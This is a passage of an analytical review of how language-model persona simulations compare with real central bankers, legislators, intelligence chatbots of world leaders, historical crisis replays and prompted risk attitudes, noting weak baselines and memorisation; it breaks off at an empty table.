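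The method also needs repeated answers to one question on a fixed scale, which few strategists have given. The CFOs had answered exactly the same question up to 12 times in three years. A general's memoirs and speeches are much longer, but they rarely contain such answers. Graham and colleagues add that real CFOs have private information, such as pending orders and boardroom discussions, which a model with public data cannot recover. A president who reads secret intelligence also has information that such a model cannot recover.

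### A simulated interest-rate committee

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main US interest rate, normally at eight meetings a year. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. Members who tend to prefer higher rates, usually because they worry about inflation, are called hawks, and those who tend to prefer lower rates are called doves. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the committee with GPT-4o, using a separate persona for each member.

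Each persona draws on the member's biography, recent public statements and apparent policy leaning. A language model also classified the member's speeches as hawkish, dovish or data-dependent, with the most recent speeches counting most. The persona for Kevin Warsh, whom the president nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, describes his speaking style as "direct, aphoristic, historically grounded". It presents him as a hawk by conviction who favours lower rates in present conditions, and lists his typical concerns, such as the central bank's credibility. Each simulated member receives economic data, news and the committee's latest statement, and recommends a rate.

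In the simulated meeting, members first discuss the economy without naming a rate. In a second round they name one, and then the chair proposes a rate and the members vote. If most members reject it, the committee adopts the median of their preferred rates.

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this simulation for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. For each one, they gave it the economic data available at the time and the actual outcome of the previous meeting. The table gives average errors in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

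| Forecast | All 218 meetings | The 74 meetings that changed the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Members' initial views, with a voting formula | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The Taylor rule is a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. At the 144 meetings where the rate didn't change, the forecast of no change was exactly right and the simulation was off by about 6 basis points. The simulation's advantage came from the other 74 meetings, where it predicted the direction of the rate change correctly 92% of the time.

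The discussion between members did not make the forecasts more accurate. A mechanical voting formula applied to the members' initial recommendations did about as well as the full meeting. The discussion did increase agreement, since dissent rose by about 40% when Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the economic round or the chair's opening.

They conclude that most of the accuracy comes from the members' initial opinions, which combine the personas with the economic data and the wording of the previous statement. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports a run without personas, so we cannot tell how much the personas contribute. The Federal Reserve often signals its next move in advance, so GPT-4o might have done equally well with the same data and statement but no personas.

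The average error also hides a weakness at the most dramatic meetings. Twelve forecasts missed by more than 25 basis points, and nine of those were for meetings that changed the rate:

| Meeting | Actual change (basis points) | Simulated change (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2008 | −75 | −35 |
| 18 March 2008 | −75 | −40 |
| 29 October 2008 | −50 | −100 |
| 15 March 2020 | −100 | −34.5 |
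| 15 June 2022 | +75 | +35.5 |
| 27 July 2022 | +75 | +37.5 |
| 21 September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| 2 November 2022 | +75 | +25.5 |
| 18 September 2024 | −50 | −4.5 |

The simulated changes are calculated from the predicted rates that Kazinnik and Sinclair list, although their text describes the simulated rises in 2022 as steps of 50 basis points, which does not match the list. The Federal Reserve moved by 75 or 100 points at seven of these meetings, and the simulated committee never moved by more than 40 at any of the seven. It overshot only in October 2008. The simulation usually predicted the direction of policy but underestimated the size of the change. In a military crisis, this kind of error could mean predicting a warning or a limited strike from a leader who is about to launch an invasion.

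These results also depend on resetting the simulation before every meeting to match what had actually happened. In slides on an earlier version, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) describe a test in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting, so errors could build up. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, notes in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that accuracy was much lower in that test. A wargame is more like that test, because nobody corrects the simulated player after each move.

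### Forecast or memory?

GPT-4o's training data cover many of these decisions, so the simulation might have reproduced memorized outcomes. When Kazinnik and Sinclair prompted the model for the outcome of each meeting without any economic data, it was right about 97.2% of them. They still argue that the simulation did not rely on memorization. Nine of its ten largest errors were at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. Its average error was also nearly the same before the training data end in October 2023 (8.2 basis points over 196 meetings) as afterwards (9.1 over 22).

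The large errors are good evidence that the simulation was not simply copying remembered decisions. Comparing errors before and after the cutoff gives much weaker evidence, because the later meetings were easier to predict. The midpoint of the target range fell from 5.375% to 3.625% over those 22 meetings, with no rises, so a forecast of no change would have missed by only 8.0 basis points on average, slightly less than the simulation did. Over the earlier 196 meetings, the same forecast would have missed by 13.1. The simulation therefore beat a forecast of no change only in the period that the model might have remembered. With only 22 later meetings, this could be chance, but memory may still explain some of the earlier success. Memory is likely to be a bigger problem for famous crises, which are covered in far more books than interest-rate decisions are.

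Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, found something similar with a different simulation of the same committee. They gave GPT-4o-mini a biography of each member and a searchable collection of the member's public statements, then asked the personas about monetary policy given the conditions before each meeting. They measured how hawkish the answers sounded and used the average to predict the decision. Over 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, this index correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change 69% of the time. Always predicting no change would have been right 47% of the time, and repeating the previous decision 78%. The index did not predict any of the six cuts. For meetings after the end of the model's training data, it was only as accurate as always predicting no change.

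Forecasts made before the event avoid the problem of memory, but few exist so far. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions that the committee would cut the rate that month and raise it in June, but it left the rate unchanged both times. After they corrected their prompts, the simulation gave the right answer for both meetings, but by then the outcomes were known. From July 2026, they planned to publish each forecast in the week before the meeting, which will be a much better test.

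### From the committee to its members

A simulated committee could get the decision right at every meeting and still misrepresent its individual members. The decision usually falls near the middle of their views, so the median could be right even if every simulated hawk were too hawkish and every simulated dove too dovish.

Matching members' votes would not show that a simulation is faithful either, because members so rarely vote against the chair. The first draft of Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) cites research showing that dissents made up fewer than 6% of all ballots between 1978 and 2023, and that no governor dissented between 2005 and 2022. A simulation in which everyone always agrees with the chair would therefore match more than 94% of ballots. In the July 2026 version, they also set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members dissent about as often as real ones, which means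 the similar rate is not evidence for the personas.

The paper's most striking result depends entirely on the accuracy of the individual personas. In an invented scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members with well-known hawks from the committee's past, and then with well-known doves. After four meetings, the two committees' interest rates were 168 basis points apart. Replacing the chair made almost no difference. They conclude that appointments to the committee matter far more than who leads it. They may be right, but no real committee has faced the same economy with two different memberships, so there is no outcome to check the figure against. If the personas exaggerate the differences between hawks and doves, the figure is too large, and the error would not show up in the 218 historical meetings.

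The details of a persona can greatly change what a simulated policymaker recommends. In an earlier version of the simulation, Warsh recommended a rate of about 3.38%, along with the most dovish members. With the fuller personas used in the historical test, he recommended 3.64%, in the middle of the committee, although the real Warsh's views had not changed. In both versions, replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair changed the committee's average decision by less than 2 basis points, so we can't tell from the committee's accuracy which simulated Warsh was closer to the real one.

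The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years, so researchers could run a better test by comparing what each member argued for with what the simulated member recommended. Kazinnik and Sinclair compare only the range of views. At the first meeting of their scenario, the simulated members' preferred rates covered 45 basis points, while a study of three meetings in the 1970s found ranges of 13, 31 and 100. Almost any plausible simulation would produce a range between 13 and 100 basis points.

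Real members may also disagree because they know different things. Holm-Hadulla points out that real policymakers follow different sources, while the simulated members all receive the same information and differ only in their personas. This matters even more for strategists, since a defence minister and a foreign minister may receive different reports about the same crisis.

Helm and Dassori did test individual personas, although not on decisions. They asked 17 personas the same 30 questions and trained a simple classifier to identify which persona gave each answer. Random guessing would be right 5.9% of the time. When the personas had only a biography, the classifier was right 13% of the time overall, but worse than chance for five of the members. When each persona could also draw on three relevant statements by the real member, accuracy rose to 48%. As with the CFOs, a small part of a person's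 own record distinguished them from others much better than a description did.

A persona can be distinctive without matching the real member, so Helm and Dassori also used the personas to rank 16 members from most dovish to most hawkish and compared the ranking with the members' reputations in the press. With three statements each, the personas put about four in five pairs of members in the right order. But averaging the members' real statements, without any simulation, gave an equally good ranking. The individual personas also added little to the index's forecasts, which were right 69% of the time whether the index used all the personas or only the chair's.

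When Helm and Dassori asked the personas directly how they would vote, the votes predicted the committee's decision correctly 53% of the time, compared with 69% for the index based on how hawkish the personas' answers sounded. This is another case where a model's description of a person's views doesn't match the choices it makes as that person, and here the choices were less accurate.

### Legislators and the party line

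Legislators' votes are public, frequent and often divided, so researchers can compare each simulated legislator's votes with the real legislator's. But most legislators vote with their party, so a simulation needs to predict votes better than a forecast based on party alone before we can conclude that it captures anything about the individual.

*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. Each prompt described the member by name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. It also included speeches from the debate to explain the proposal, with the names of speakers and parties removed. The training data for the main model, Llama 3.1 70B, end before the first of these votes, so the model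 could not have remembered the results.

The researchers scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false predictions of each option. The best simulation scored 0.793. As 77% of the real votes were in favour, a forecast that every member always votes in favour scores 0.666. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows which parts of the description helped:

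| Information about the member | Weighted F1 score |
|---|---|
| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| All seven attributes | 0.728 |

Most of the improvement came from the party or group, and other details added very little. In the larger model, a longer persona based on the member's Wikipedia article did slightly worse than the short list of attributes. So a description can help when it names a group whose members usually act together, which is different from capturing an individual. Kreutner and colleagues do not report how accurate it would have been to predict that every member follows the national party. That forecast requires knowing how the party will vote, which the model had to infer. It predicted the majority position of the European groups correctly in 86% of cases.

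The simulation was worst where members departed from the usual pattern. It almost never predicted abstentions, which are often tactical. Kreutner and colleagues suggest this is partly because a simulated politician faces no consequences for defying their group, while a real one risks their career. Accuracy was also lowest for the groups on the far left and far right. Without a persona, the model voted for all but four of the 47 proposals, so these groups were furthest from its default.

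Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups were also easier to sway. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches in the prompt with invented ones that argued the opposite side, these simulated members changed their votes much more often than simulated centrists did. A simulated hardliner may therefore be persuaded by arguments that the real one would dismiss, which could mislead anyone who uses the simulation to rehearse a negotiation.

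*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (Helm, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins of members of Congress with the party line. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B each member's name and a relevant post from the member's Twitter account. For each of 13 bills, the twins then wrote new posts in answer to 20 questions about the bill. The researchers predicted votes from these posts, without asking the twins to vote. They converted the posts into numbers that represent their meaning, and predicted that each member would vote like the members whose twins had written the most similar posts.

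The median accuracy across the bills was 87%, compared with 62% for the same method applied to the members' real posts. Since the real posts were often about other subjects, the model seems to have added useful knowledge about where each member would stand. On some bills, though, the twins did worse than a forecast that everyone votes with the party. The two methods were about equally accurate when the party line was a good guide to the votes, and the twins did better when it wasn't. Helm and colleagues also found that senators were more likely to break with their party if their twins' posts resembled those of party colleagues in the House who had already done so. That result comes from only four bills, but it is some evidence that the twins captured differences within a party.

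The method works only after other people have voted on the same bill, because it uses their votes to learn what the differences between the posts mean. A head of state deciding whether to go to war usually decides first, so there are no colleagues' votes to base a prediction on. Some of the bills, including a 2021 pandemic relief act, were also old enough that their results could have been in the model's training data.

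## Reconstructions of named leaders and historical crises

Finance chiefs and legislators leave hundreds of answers or votes that researchers can compare with a simulation. Presidents and generals make far fewer comparable decisions, so tests of how well models simulate them have been much weaker.

The CIA's chatbot is the best-known attempt to simulate particular leaders. According to The Star, the agency had been developing it for about two years by January 2025. CIA analysts already combine spies' reports with public information to write profiles that predict how foreign leaders will behave, and the chatbot helps by letting them question a virtual version of the leader. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had deployed it. Nover writes in *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the CIA wanted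 the public to know about this project, unlike many of its others.

The press accounts of the tool do not describe its underlying model, the information in its persona prompts or any test of its accuracy, and the CIA does not appear to have published such a test. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years.

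The agency could test the chatbot better than most academics could. It could record the virtual leader's predictions before each summit or military exercise and compare them with what the real leader did. It may also have intelligence on what leaders said in private, which would help show whether the simulated reasoning was right. A fair test would also compare the chatbot's predictions with those of analysts who had not used it and with a simple rule, such as assuming the leader will continue the present policy.

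Analysts can't judge a chatbot's simulation of a leader by how much it sounds like that leader. In *Large Language Models Can Impersonate Politicians and Other Public Figures* (2024), Herbold and colleagues had a language model answer questions from a British television debate while impersonating people who had taken part. A cross-section of the British public rated the imitations as more authentic and relevant than the real answers. The model may have matched the public's idea of each politician better than the politician did. The study did not test whether the model would make the same decisions as the people it imitated.

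### Profiling leaders from a distance

Long before language models existed, political psychologists studied leaders they could not interview. In 1978, CIA profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat helped Jimmy Carter prepare for the Camp David talks between Israel and Egypt. Two widely used academic methods, operational code analysis and leadership trait analysis, infer a leader's beliefs or personality by counting features of his public statements.

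An operational code is a set of beliefs about how politics works and how best to act in it. In 1969 the American political scientist Alexander George reduced it to ten questions, one of which asks how a leader calculates, controls and accepts risks. Later researchers turned the questions into scores. They sort the verbs that a leader uses for his own side's actions into six categories, which range from punishing and threatening to promising and rewarding. If p is the share of verbs in each category, then

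risk score = 1 − (6/5) × (1 − Σp²)

A leader who uses all six categories equally often scores 0 and counts as risk-averse, because he hedges between many tactics, while a leader who uses only one category scores 1 and counts as risk-accepting.

The score measures how varied a leader's tactics are, at least in his speeches, so a leader who only ever describes his country as appealing for peace would also score 1. It doesn't show what odds a leader would accept, which makes it quite different from the risk attitude that economists measure with gambles.

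Leadership trait analysis, developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, scores seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and belief in one's own ability to control events. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches, because speechwriters write the speeches. Risk attitude is not one of the seven traits. Hermann comes closest to it when she expects leaders who score high on both need for power and belief in their own control to challenge the limits on what they can do. Such leaders might choose bolder policies, but her expectation does not show how bad the odds must be before they back down.

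Researchers could use a language model to do the counting in these methods, which would be easy to check against human coders. They could also put the finished profile in a persona prompt, but they would then need to show that the profile improves predictions of the leader's decisions.

### Three attempts to replay history

Several research teams have used language models to replay famous crises and compared the results with history. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) simulated a period of constant warfare in ancient China and the outbreak of the two world wars. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to demonstrate a system that designs social experiments automatically. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) turned the same crisis into a two-player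 game.

| Study | Who was simulated | How agreement was scored | Could the model have known the ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | States | Overlap with real alliances, declarations of war and mobilisations | Possibly, although the names were disguised |
| Guo and colleagues | Two states, with settings for their leaders | Similarity in meaning between simulated and real actions | Yes |
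| Jansen and Pehlke | Two players with assigned roles | Whether each move was of the same type as in history, and whether the path de-escalated | Very probably |

None of the three simulated a particular person in any depth. WarAgent's profile of Britain covers the size of its army and navy, its population and its economy, but describes its leadership only as a constitutional monarchy with "pragmatic and stoic governance". Its profile of Germany describes an aggressive autocracy, not Kaiser Wilhelm II himself. Guo and colleagues give each leader a risk tolerance, set in their historical scenario at 0.5 for the American and 0.6 for the Soviet. But these numbers come from a script that a language model wrote, not from measuring Kennedy's or Khrushchev's attitudes to risk. Jansen and Pehlke's system writes a short role description for each player. None of the three describes using an operational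 code or a trait analysis to build its personas.

### What the agreement scores measure

In WarAgent, each state chooses in every round from actions such as forming an alliance, mobilising its army, declaring war or waiting. The First World War simulation starts with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Hua and colleagues compared the situation after six rounds with the real one in early August 1914, and averaged the results over seven runs. With GPT-4, the simulation scored 78% for alliances, 55% for declarations of war and 92% for mobilisation.

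A high mobilisation score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The score divides the number of states that mobilised both in the simulation and in reality by the number that mobilised in either. All eight states except the United States mobilised in reality, so a forecast that all eight would mobilise would score 87.5%. Claude 2 scored 98%, although Hua and colleagues considered its simulations too illogical to be sensible. The simulated states also mobilised when they had no reason to. In three further runs with GPT-4, the only news was that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, but all eight states had mobilised by the fifth round. None declared war.

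The score for declarations of war has a different problem. It covers the period up to 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared war on Germany, but the list of correct answers omits that declaration. Britain and Germany went to war in only one of the seven GPT-4 runs, so the other six missed one of the most important decisions of the crisis without lowering their scores.

Other experiments with WarAgent suggest that the simulated states responded more to the tone of their instructions than to their military position. States declared war in the first round when the instructions encouraged aggressive action, but went ten rounds without a war when the instructions urged caution. Yet when Hua and colleagues cut the German army and navy to about a third of their real size and tripled France's, Germany still entered the war in round four on average, about as early as before. The real German general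 staff would presumably have been more careful with a third of the army. A simulation that ignores such a change is not weighing risks as a strategist would, although each of these results rests on only a few runs.

Guo and colleagues scored their simulation by comparing descriptions of what the two states did with descriptions of what the real governments did. GPT-5 mini rated the similarity at 72.5 out of 100, while Sentence-BERT, an older program that compares the meaning of sentences, gave 53.5. The simulated crisis ended in a peaceful but tense settlement, as the real one did. Guo and colleagues then forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line throughout, and they also tried removing parts of the system:

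| Version of the simulation | Similarity to history (GPT-5 mini) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.5 |
| Kennedy forced to take a hard line | 66.3 |
| No simulated emotions or specialist knowledge | 63.2 |
| No feedback from the AI "director" | 59.6 |
| No AI "director" | 51.4 |
| Simple identity labels only | 42.1 |

The version with the hardline Kennedy ended in fighting between American and Soviet forces, yet its score fell by only about 6 points, and by less than 3 on Sentence-BERT. It still scored as closer to history than a version with an ordinary Kennedy but no simulated emotions or specialist knowledge. A score that barely falls when a crisis ends in fighting instead of a settlement is a poor measure of whether a simulation reproduces a leader's decisions. The drop may be small partly because descriptions of a blockade and an air strike are similar, since both involve American forces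 acting against missiles in Cuba.

In the full system, an AI director also helps keep events close to history. It compares them with a script and, when they depart from it, introduces a new event to bring them back. Guo and colleagues also asked for the first scenario to follow the real crisis as accurately as possible, and revised their request in response to earlier results. A settlement at the end of such a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the simulated leaders would have reached one on their own.

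In Jansen and Pehlke's method, two personas take turns to propose up to three actions each, which produces a tree of possible sequences up to four moves long. A separate language model gives each player a payoff for every possible ending. The system then uses backward induction, a standard method in game theory, to find the path the players would follow if each always chose what was best for itself. Backward induction starts with the last move. Suppose the Soviet player moves last and would get 5 from withdrawing the missiles and −100 from fighting. It will withdraw, so the American player can expect a blockade on the previous move to lead to withdrawal.

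This produced one path in each of 60 runs, and 56 of them (93%) counted as de-escalation overall. The individual moves were much less accurate. Jansen and Pehlke compared them with a published game-theoretic history of the crisis, using GPT-5 Thinking to sort each move into one of four types:

| Move | Type of move in the published history | Match in the 17 three-move paths | Match in the 43 four-move paths |
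|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escalation: blockade and public warning | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | Signal: public defiance, private willingness to talk | 29% | 44% |
| 3 | De-escalation: exchange of assurances | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | De-escalation: withdrawal of the missiles | – | 100% |

Only 5 of the shorter paths matched history on the second move and 15 of the longer ones on the third, so at most 20 of the 60 paths can have matched it throughout. The simulation usually reached the right kind of ending, but through a different sequence of moves.

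An ending without nuclear war was also easy to reach, because a model that assigns payoffs will presumably rate nuclear war as terrible for both sides, and backward induction will then lead almost any two players to avoid it. The method gives risk attitude no direct role, because each ending has a fixed payoff and nothing in the game tree happens by chance. Much of the danger in 1962 came from events that neither leader fully controlled, such as the downing of an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. Leaders with different attitudes to that danger might have chosen very differently.

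### Whether the models remembered the ending

Hindsight leakage is hard to rule out in any of these studies. Guo and colleagues' request to the system began "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis", and neither they nor Jansen and Pehlke describe any attempt to disguise the crisis. In the central bank study, GPT-4o could recall even the outcomes of most interest-rate meetings.

Hua and colleagues did more to prevent the model from relying on its memory of real events. They replaced the names of the countries, made small changes to the facts and ran two checks. In one, they trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the First World War never happened, then repeated the simulation. A world war still broke out, which they took as evidence that the model was not relying on memory. But the war could also have broken out because 108 examples were too few to outweigh everything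 else GPT-3.5 had learned about 1914. Its simulations also tended to produce wars that made no sense, such as one between Britain and France, so these wars may have had little to do with history.

In the other check, they restored the real names and told the models to replicate the historical record. GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 all scored 97.43% for alliances and 100% for mobilisation, with little variation between runs. With disguised names, the three models' results had differed widely, which is good evidence that the models were not simply reciting history in the disguised simulations. Hindsight leakage can lower scores as well as raise them. GPT-4's score for declarations of war fell from 55% to 14% because the models listed declarations from the whole war instead of its first weeks.

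However, this check changed both the names and the instructions. It shows what the models do when instructed to recall history, but most users would name a leader and ask for a realistic simulation. A run with real names and the original instructions would show how much the models rely on recall in that case. Asking each model to identify the war after a disguised run would also help. Current models can recall much more history than those of 2023, and they might recognise the murder of an archduke even with the countries renamed.

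### A better test on the 1962 crisis

Simulating Kennedy's advisers would test a model's fidelity to particular people better than reproducing the outcome of the crisis does. The advisers had seen much the same intelligence but disagreed, and declassified recordings and minutes show what many of them argued. By 19 October 1962, three days after Kennedy learned of the missiles, several wanted an air strike, including former secretary of state Dean Acheson, treasury secretary Douglas Dillon and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Others, including defence secretary Robert McNamara and attorney general Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, preferred a blockade.

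Faithful simulations of these advisers should divide in the same way. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Jansen and Pehlke tested this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

Each simulated adviser would receive the same briefing, limited to what the real advisers knew on 19 October. Each would also have a profile based only on what the real adviser had said and done before the crisis. The profile should not call anyone a hawk or a dove. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), for example, the hawkish leader of a fictional country has the goal of preserving its sovereignty "even if it requires starting a war". A hawk and a dove with instructions like these will probably behave differently, but only because the prompts already specify how willing each is to go to war.

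Researchers could then ask each simulated adviser to choose between the options and rate how strongly he favours an air strike over a blockade. To measure risk attitude more directly, they could ask for the lowest chance of destroying all the missiles at which he would prefer the air strike. They should also ask how likely he thinks Soviet retaliation is, to separate his risk attitude from his estimate of the risk.

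A simple way to score the simulation would be to pair each adviser who wanted an air strike with each who wanted a blockade, then count the share of pairs in which the simulation has the first favour the strike more strongly. With five advisers on each side, there are 25 pairs, and guessing would get half right on average. Ten people can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a perfect score would come up by chance only once in 252 attempts. With three advisers on each side, the figure would be one in 20, which is much weaker evidence. Running each simulation a thousand times would make its average answer more precise but would not change these odds, because the number of real advisers stays the same.

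The simulated advisers would probably be easy to tell apart under their real names, since many books describe who wanted what. The researchers should repeat the test with the names, countries and weapons disguised, then ask the model whether it recognises the crisis or the adviser. If the score falls from 25 correct pairs to 14, memory of the historical positions is the likely explanation. But some of the fall could come from losing legitimate knowledge about the adviser's earlier career, which a real name also provides. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers could swap the names on Acheson's and McNamara's profiles. A simulation that relies on remembered positions will still recommend an air strike for "Acheson", while one that uses the profile will recommend a blockade.

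The test also needs a comparison with simulations given only a job title. A model might correctly guess that a general would favour force, but this would not help it distinguish Dillon from McNamara, who were both civilian cabinet members and former business executives.

Advisers who changed their minds would be the hardest to simulate. On 18 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued against any action because he feared Soviet retaliation against Berlin. The next day he favoured an air strike. A simulated Bundy that recommended an air strike on both days would pass the 19 October test but miss the shift from the day before. Even a good simulation might miss it, because Bundy seems to have changed his mind after a sleepless night and a talk with the president rather than because of new intelligence.

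## Controlled experiments on prompted risk attitudes

To simulate one of Kennedy's advisers with a persona prompt, a researcher has to give the model that adviser's attitude to risk without changing anything else about him. Researchers can test whether a prompt does this in laboratory experiments, where they change a few words of the prompt and measure how the model's choices change. Replaying a historical crisis cannot show this, because too many things differ between runs.

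### Risk attitudes without a persona

A model has a risk attitude of sorts even without a persona, but that attitude depends on how researchers measure it. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, gave GPT-4o 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's study and asked for its certainty equivalent for each. Nearly all its answers were at or close to the gamble's expected value, so on this test GPT-4o was risk-neutral, unlike the students in the original study. Yet in the lottery study described earlier, GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the human participants. The difference may come from Hartley and colleagues' prompt, which told GPT-4o to think step by step and give a reason. This probably encouraged it to calculate the expected value and report that.

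Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested loss framing with stories instead of bare gambles. He gave seven scenarios to GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a guaranteed 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options had the same expected value. In one scenario, a maritime crisis, the model leads a country whose rival has occupied disputed islands, and it can negotiate, match the rival's forces, or escalate. The gain version presents the crisis as an opportunity to strengthen the country's position, and the loss version presents it as a threat to the country's sovereignty.

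Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2. The framing effect is the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so a positive number matches the usual human pattern of taking more risk to avoid losses.

| Scenario | Chose the safe option (gain version) | Chose the safe option (loss version) | Framing effect (lowest and highest model) |
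|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

Payne's results only partly support the claim in his abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. The largest effect by far was in the championship game, a civilian scenario. Averaged over the five models, the effect was about +0.38 in the three civilian scenarios and +0.22 in the four that Payne classes as military. In support of the claim, every model showed the human pattern in the two English-language territorial disputes, while framing had almost no effect in the merger and the opposite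 effect in the career change.

The championship result may come from the difference in score rather than the framing. In the gain version the game is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who is that far behind has good reason to gamble whatever his attitude to risk, because playing safe means losing. The territorial disputes are a better test, since the rival has occupied the same territory in both versions and only the description changes.

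In those disputes, the models that stopped negotiating nearly always switched to matching the rival's forces. They escalated in only 1 of 720 decisions in the three English-language military scenarios, and in 12 of 245 in the French one. This does not show that they dislike risk, because an all-out military operation has downsides, such as casualties, that Payne's points leave out.

The framing effect also varied by model. In the border dispute, it was +0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning and +0.24 for Gemini. In the trade dispute, Gemini took more risk when the prompt described gains, while the other four models hardly changed. A simulated president's reaction to losing territory could therefore depend partly on which company's model the user picks. Payne did not test people on the scenarios, so we can't tell which model comes closest to a human leader.

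When Payne rewrote the problem in mathematical notation, the framing effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 called the three options equal in 396 of 400 runs, and when he made them choose, they took the certain option every time. In the solutions Payne quotes, o3 treats value as proportional to points, which makes the options equal by definition, so this version tested arithmetic more than risk attitude. In the stories, however, o3 still took more risk in the loss versions of the territorial disputes, even though it worked out the expected values in about 85% of the military runs.

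Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared a model with people on a task in which both had to learn the risks from experience. The player chooses one of nine locations in each round. Location 1 pays 1 point, location 2 pays 4, and so on up to 81 points for location 9, but a predator is more likely to attack at the higher locations, and an attack costs 10 points. The researchers summarised each player's risk attitude with a number θ, using the formula

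value = V × reward^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

where V is the player's current estimate of the chance of escaping attack. A θ of 1 is risk-neutral, and a lower one is risk-averse. Suppose a player thinks there is a 60% chance of escaping at location 6, which pays 36 points, and a 95% chance at location 2. With a θ of 1, the two locations are worth 17.6 and 3.3, so the player prefers location 6. With a θ of 0.33 they are worth 1.10 and 1.39, and the player prefers location 2.

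Without a persona, Llama 3.3 70B had an average θ of 0.65, not far below the average of 0.74 for 764 people. But the standard deviation was only 0.19 between runs of the model, compared with 0.33 between people, a dispersion ratio of 0.58. The model resembled a person slightly more cautious than average, and repeated runs varied less than real people did, so Okada and colleagues turned to personas.

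### Direction and amount

Suppose a real general finds a sure 40 exactly as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing. A model's equivalent figure is 50 without a persona and 10 when the prompt calls it cautious. The prompt moves the model in the right direction but makes the simulation worse, because the figure is now off by 30 instead of 10. Testing whether "cautious" makes a model more cautious is therefore not enough to show that it simulates a particular strategist. The prompted model also has to match the level of risk that this person accepts.

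Most experiments test only the direction in which a prompt shifts a model's risk attitude. Hartley and colleagues measured GPT-4o's default attitude, then gave it personas made of adjectives for one Big Five trait at a time, at several levels of intensity. They fitted the parameters of prospect theory to its answers. Personas with more openness to experience took more risk to make gains (openness had a correlation of 0.63 with the exponent for gains) and less risk to avoid losses (0.44 with the exponent for losses). Both findings match earlier research on people, but both relationships were reversed in the older GPT-4-Turbo.

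Even in GPT-4o, no persona made the model risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses in absolute terms, so a user could not have used this method to create a commander who likes to gamble. A single trait could also change several parameters, as openness did with loss aversion and both exponents. Agreeableness had no clear effect on the exponents but had the strongest link of any trait with loss aversion.

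Liu and colleagues found that personas differed in realistic ways in a simple task but barely differed in a harder one. When each persona could invest up to $10 in a stock fund, Llama-3-8B invested an average of $6.33 as a man and $5.11 as a woman, and less for personas in their fifties than for those in their twenties. These differences agree with research on real investors. In the gambles described earlier, where male and female personas barely differed, the choice of model mattered far more than the persona. The fitted exponent for gains was about 1.22 for Llama and 1.005 for the second model, OLMo-2-7B. Llama also gave losses only about half the weight of equal gains, the opposite of human loss aversion.

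Liu and colleagues then trained the models to express risk attitudes that suited each persona. A language model produced the training labels by classifying each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. This training could make a model more consistent with its own stereotypes about age and sex, but it can't teach the model how much risk a real person accepts.

Okada and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on amount. They tested eight short persona texts on the foraging task, with 50 runs of Llama 3.3 70B for each text. None of the texts mentioned the task.

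| Main point of the persona text | Risk attitude (θ) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
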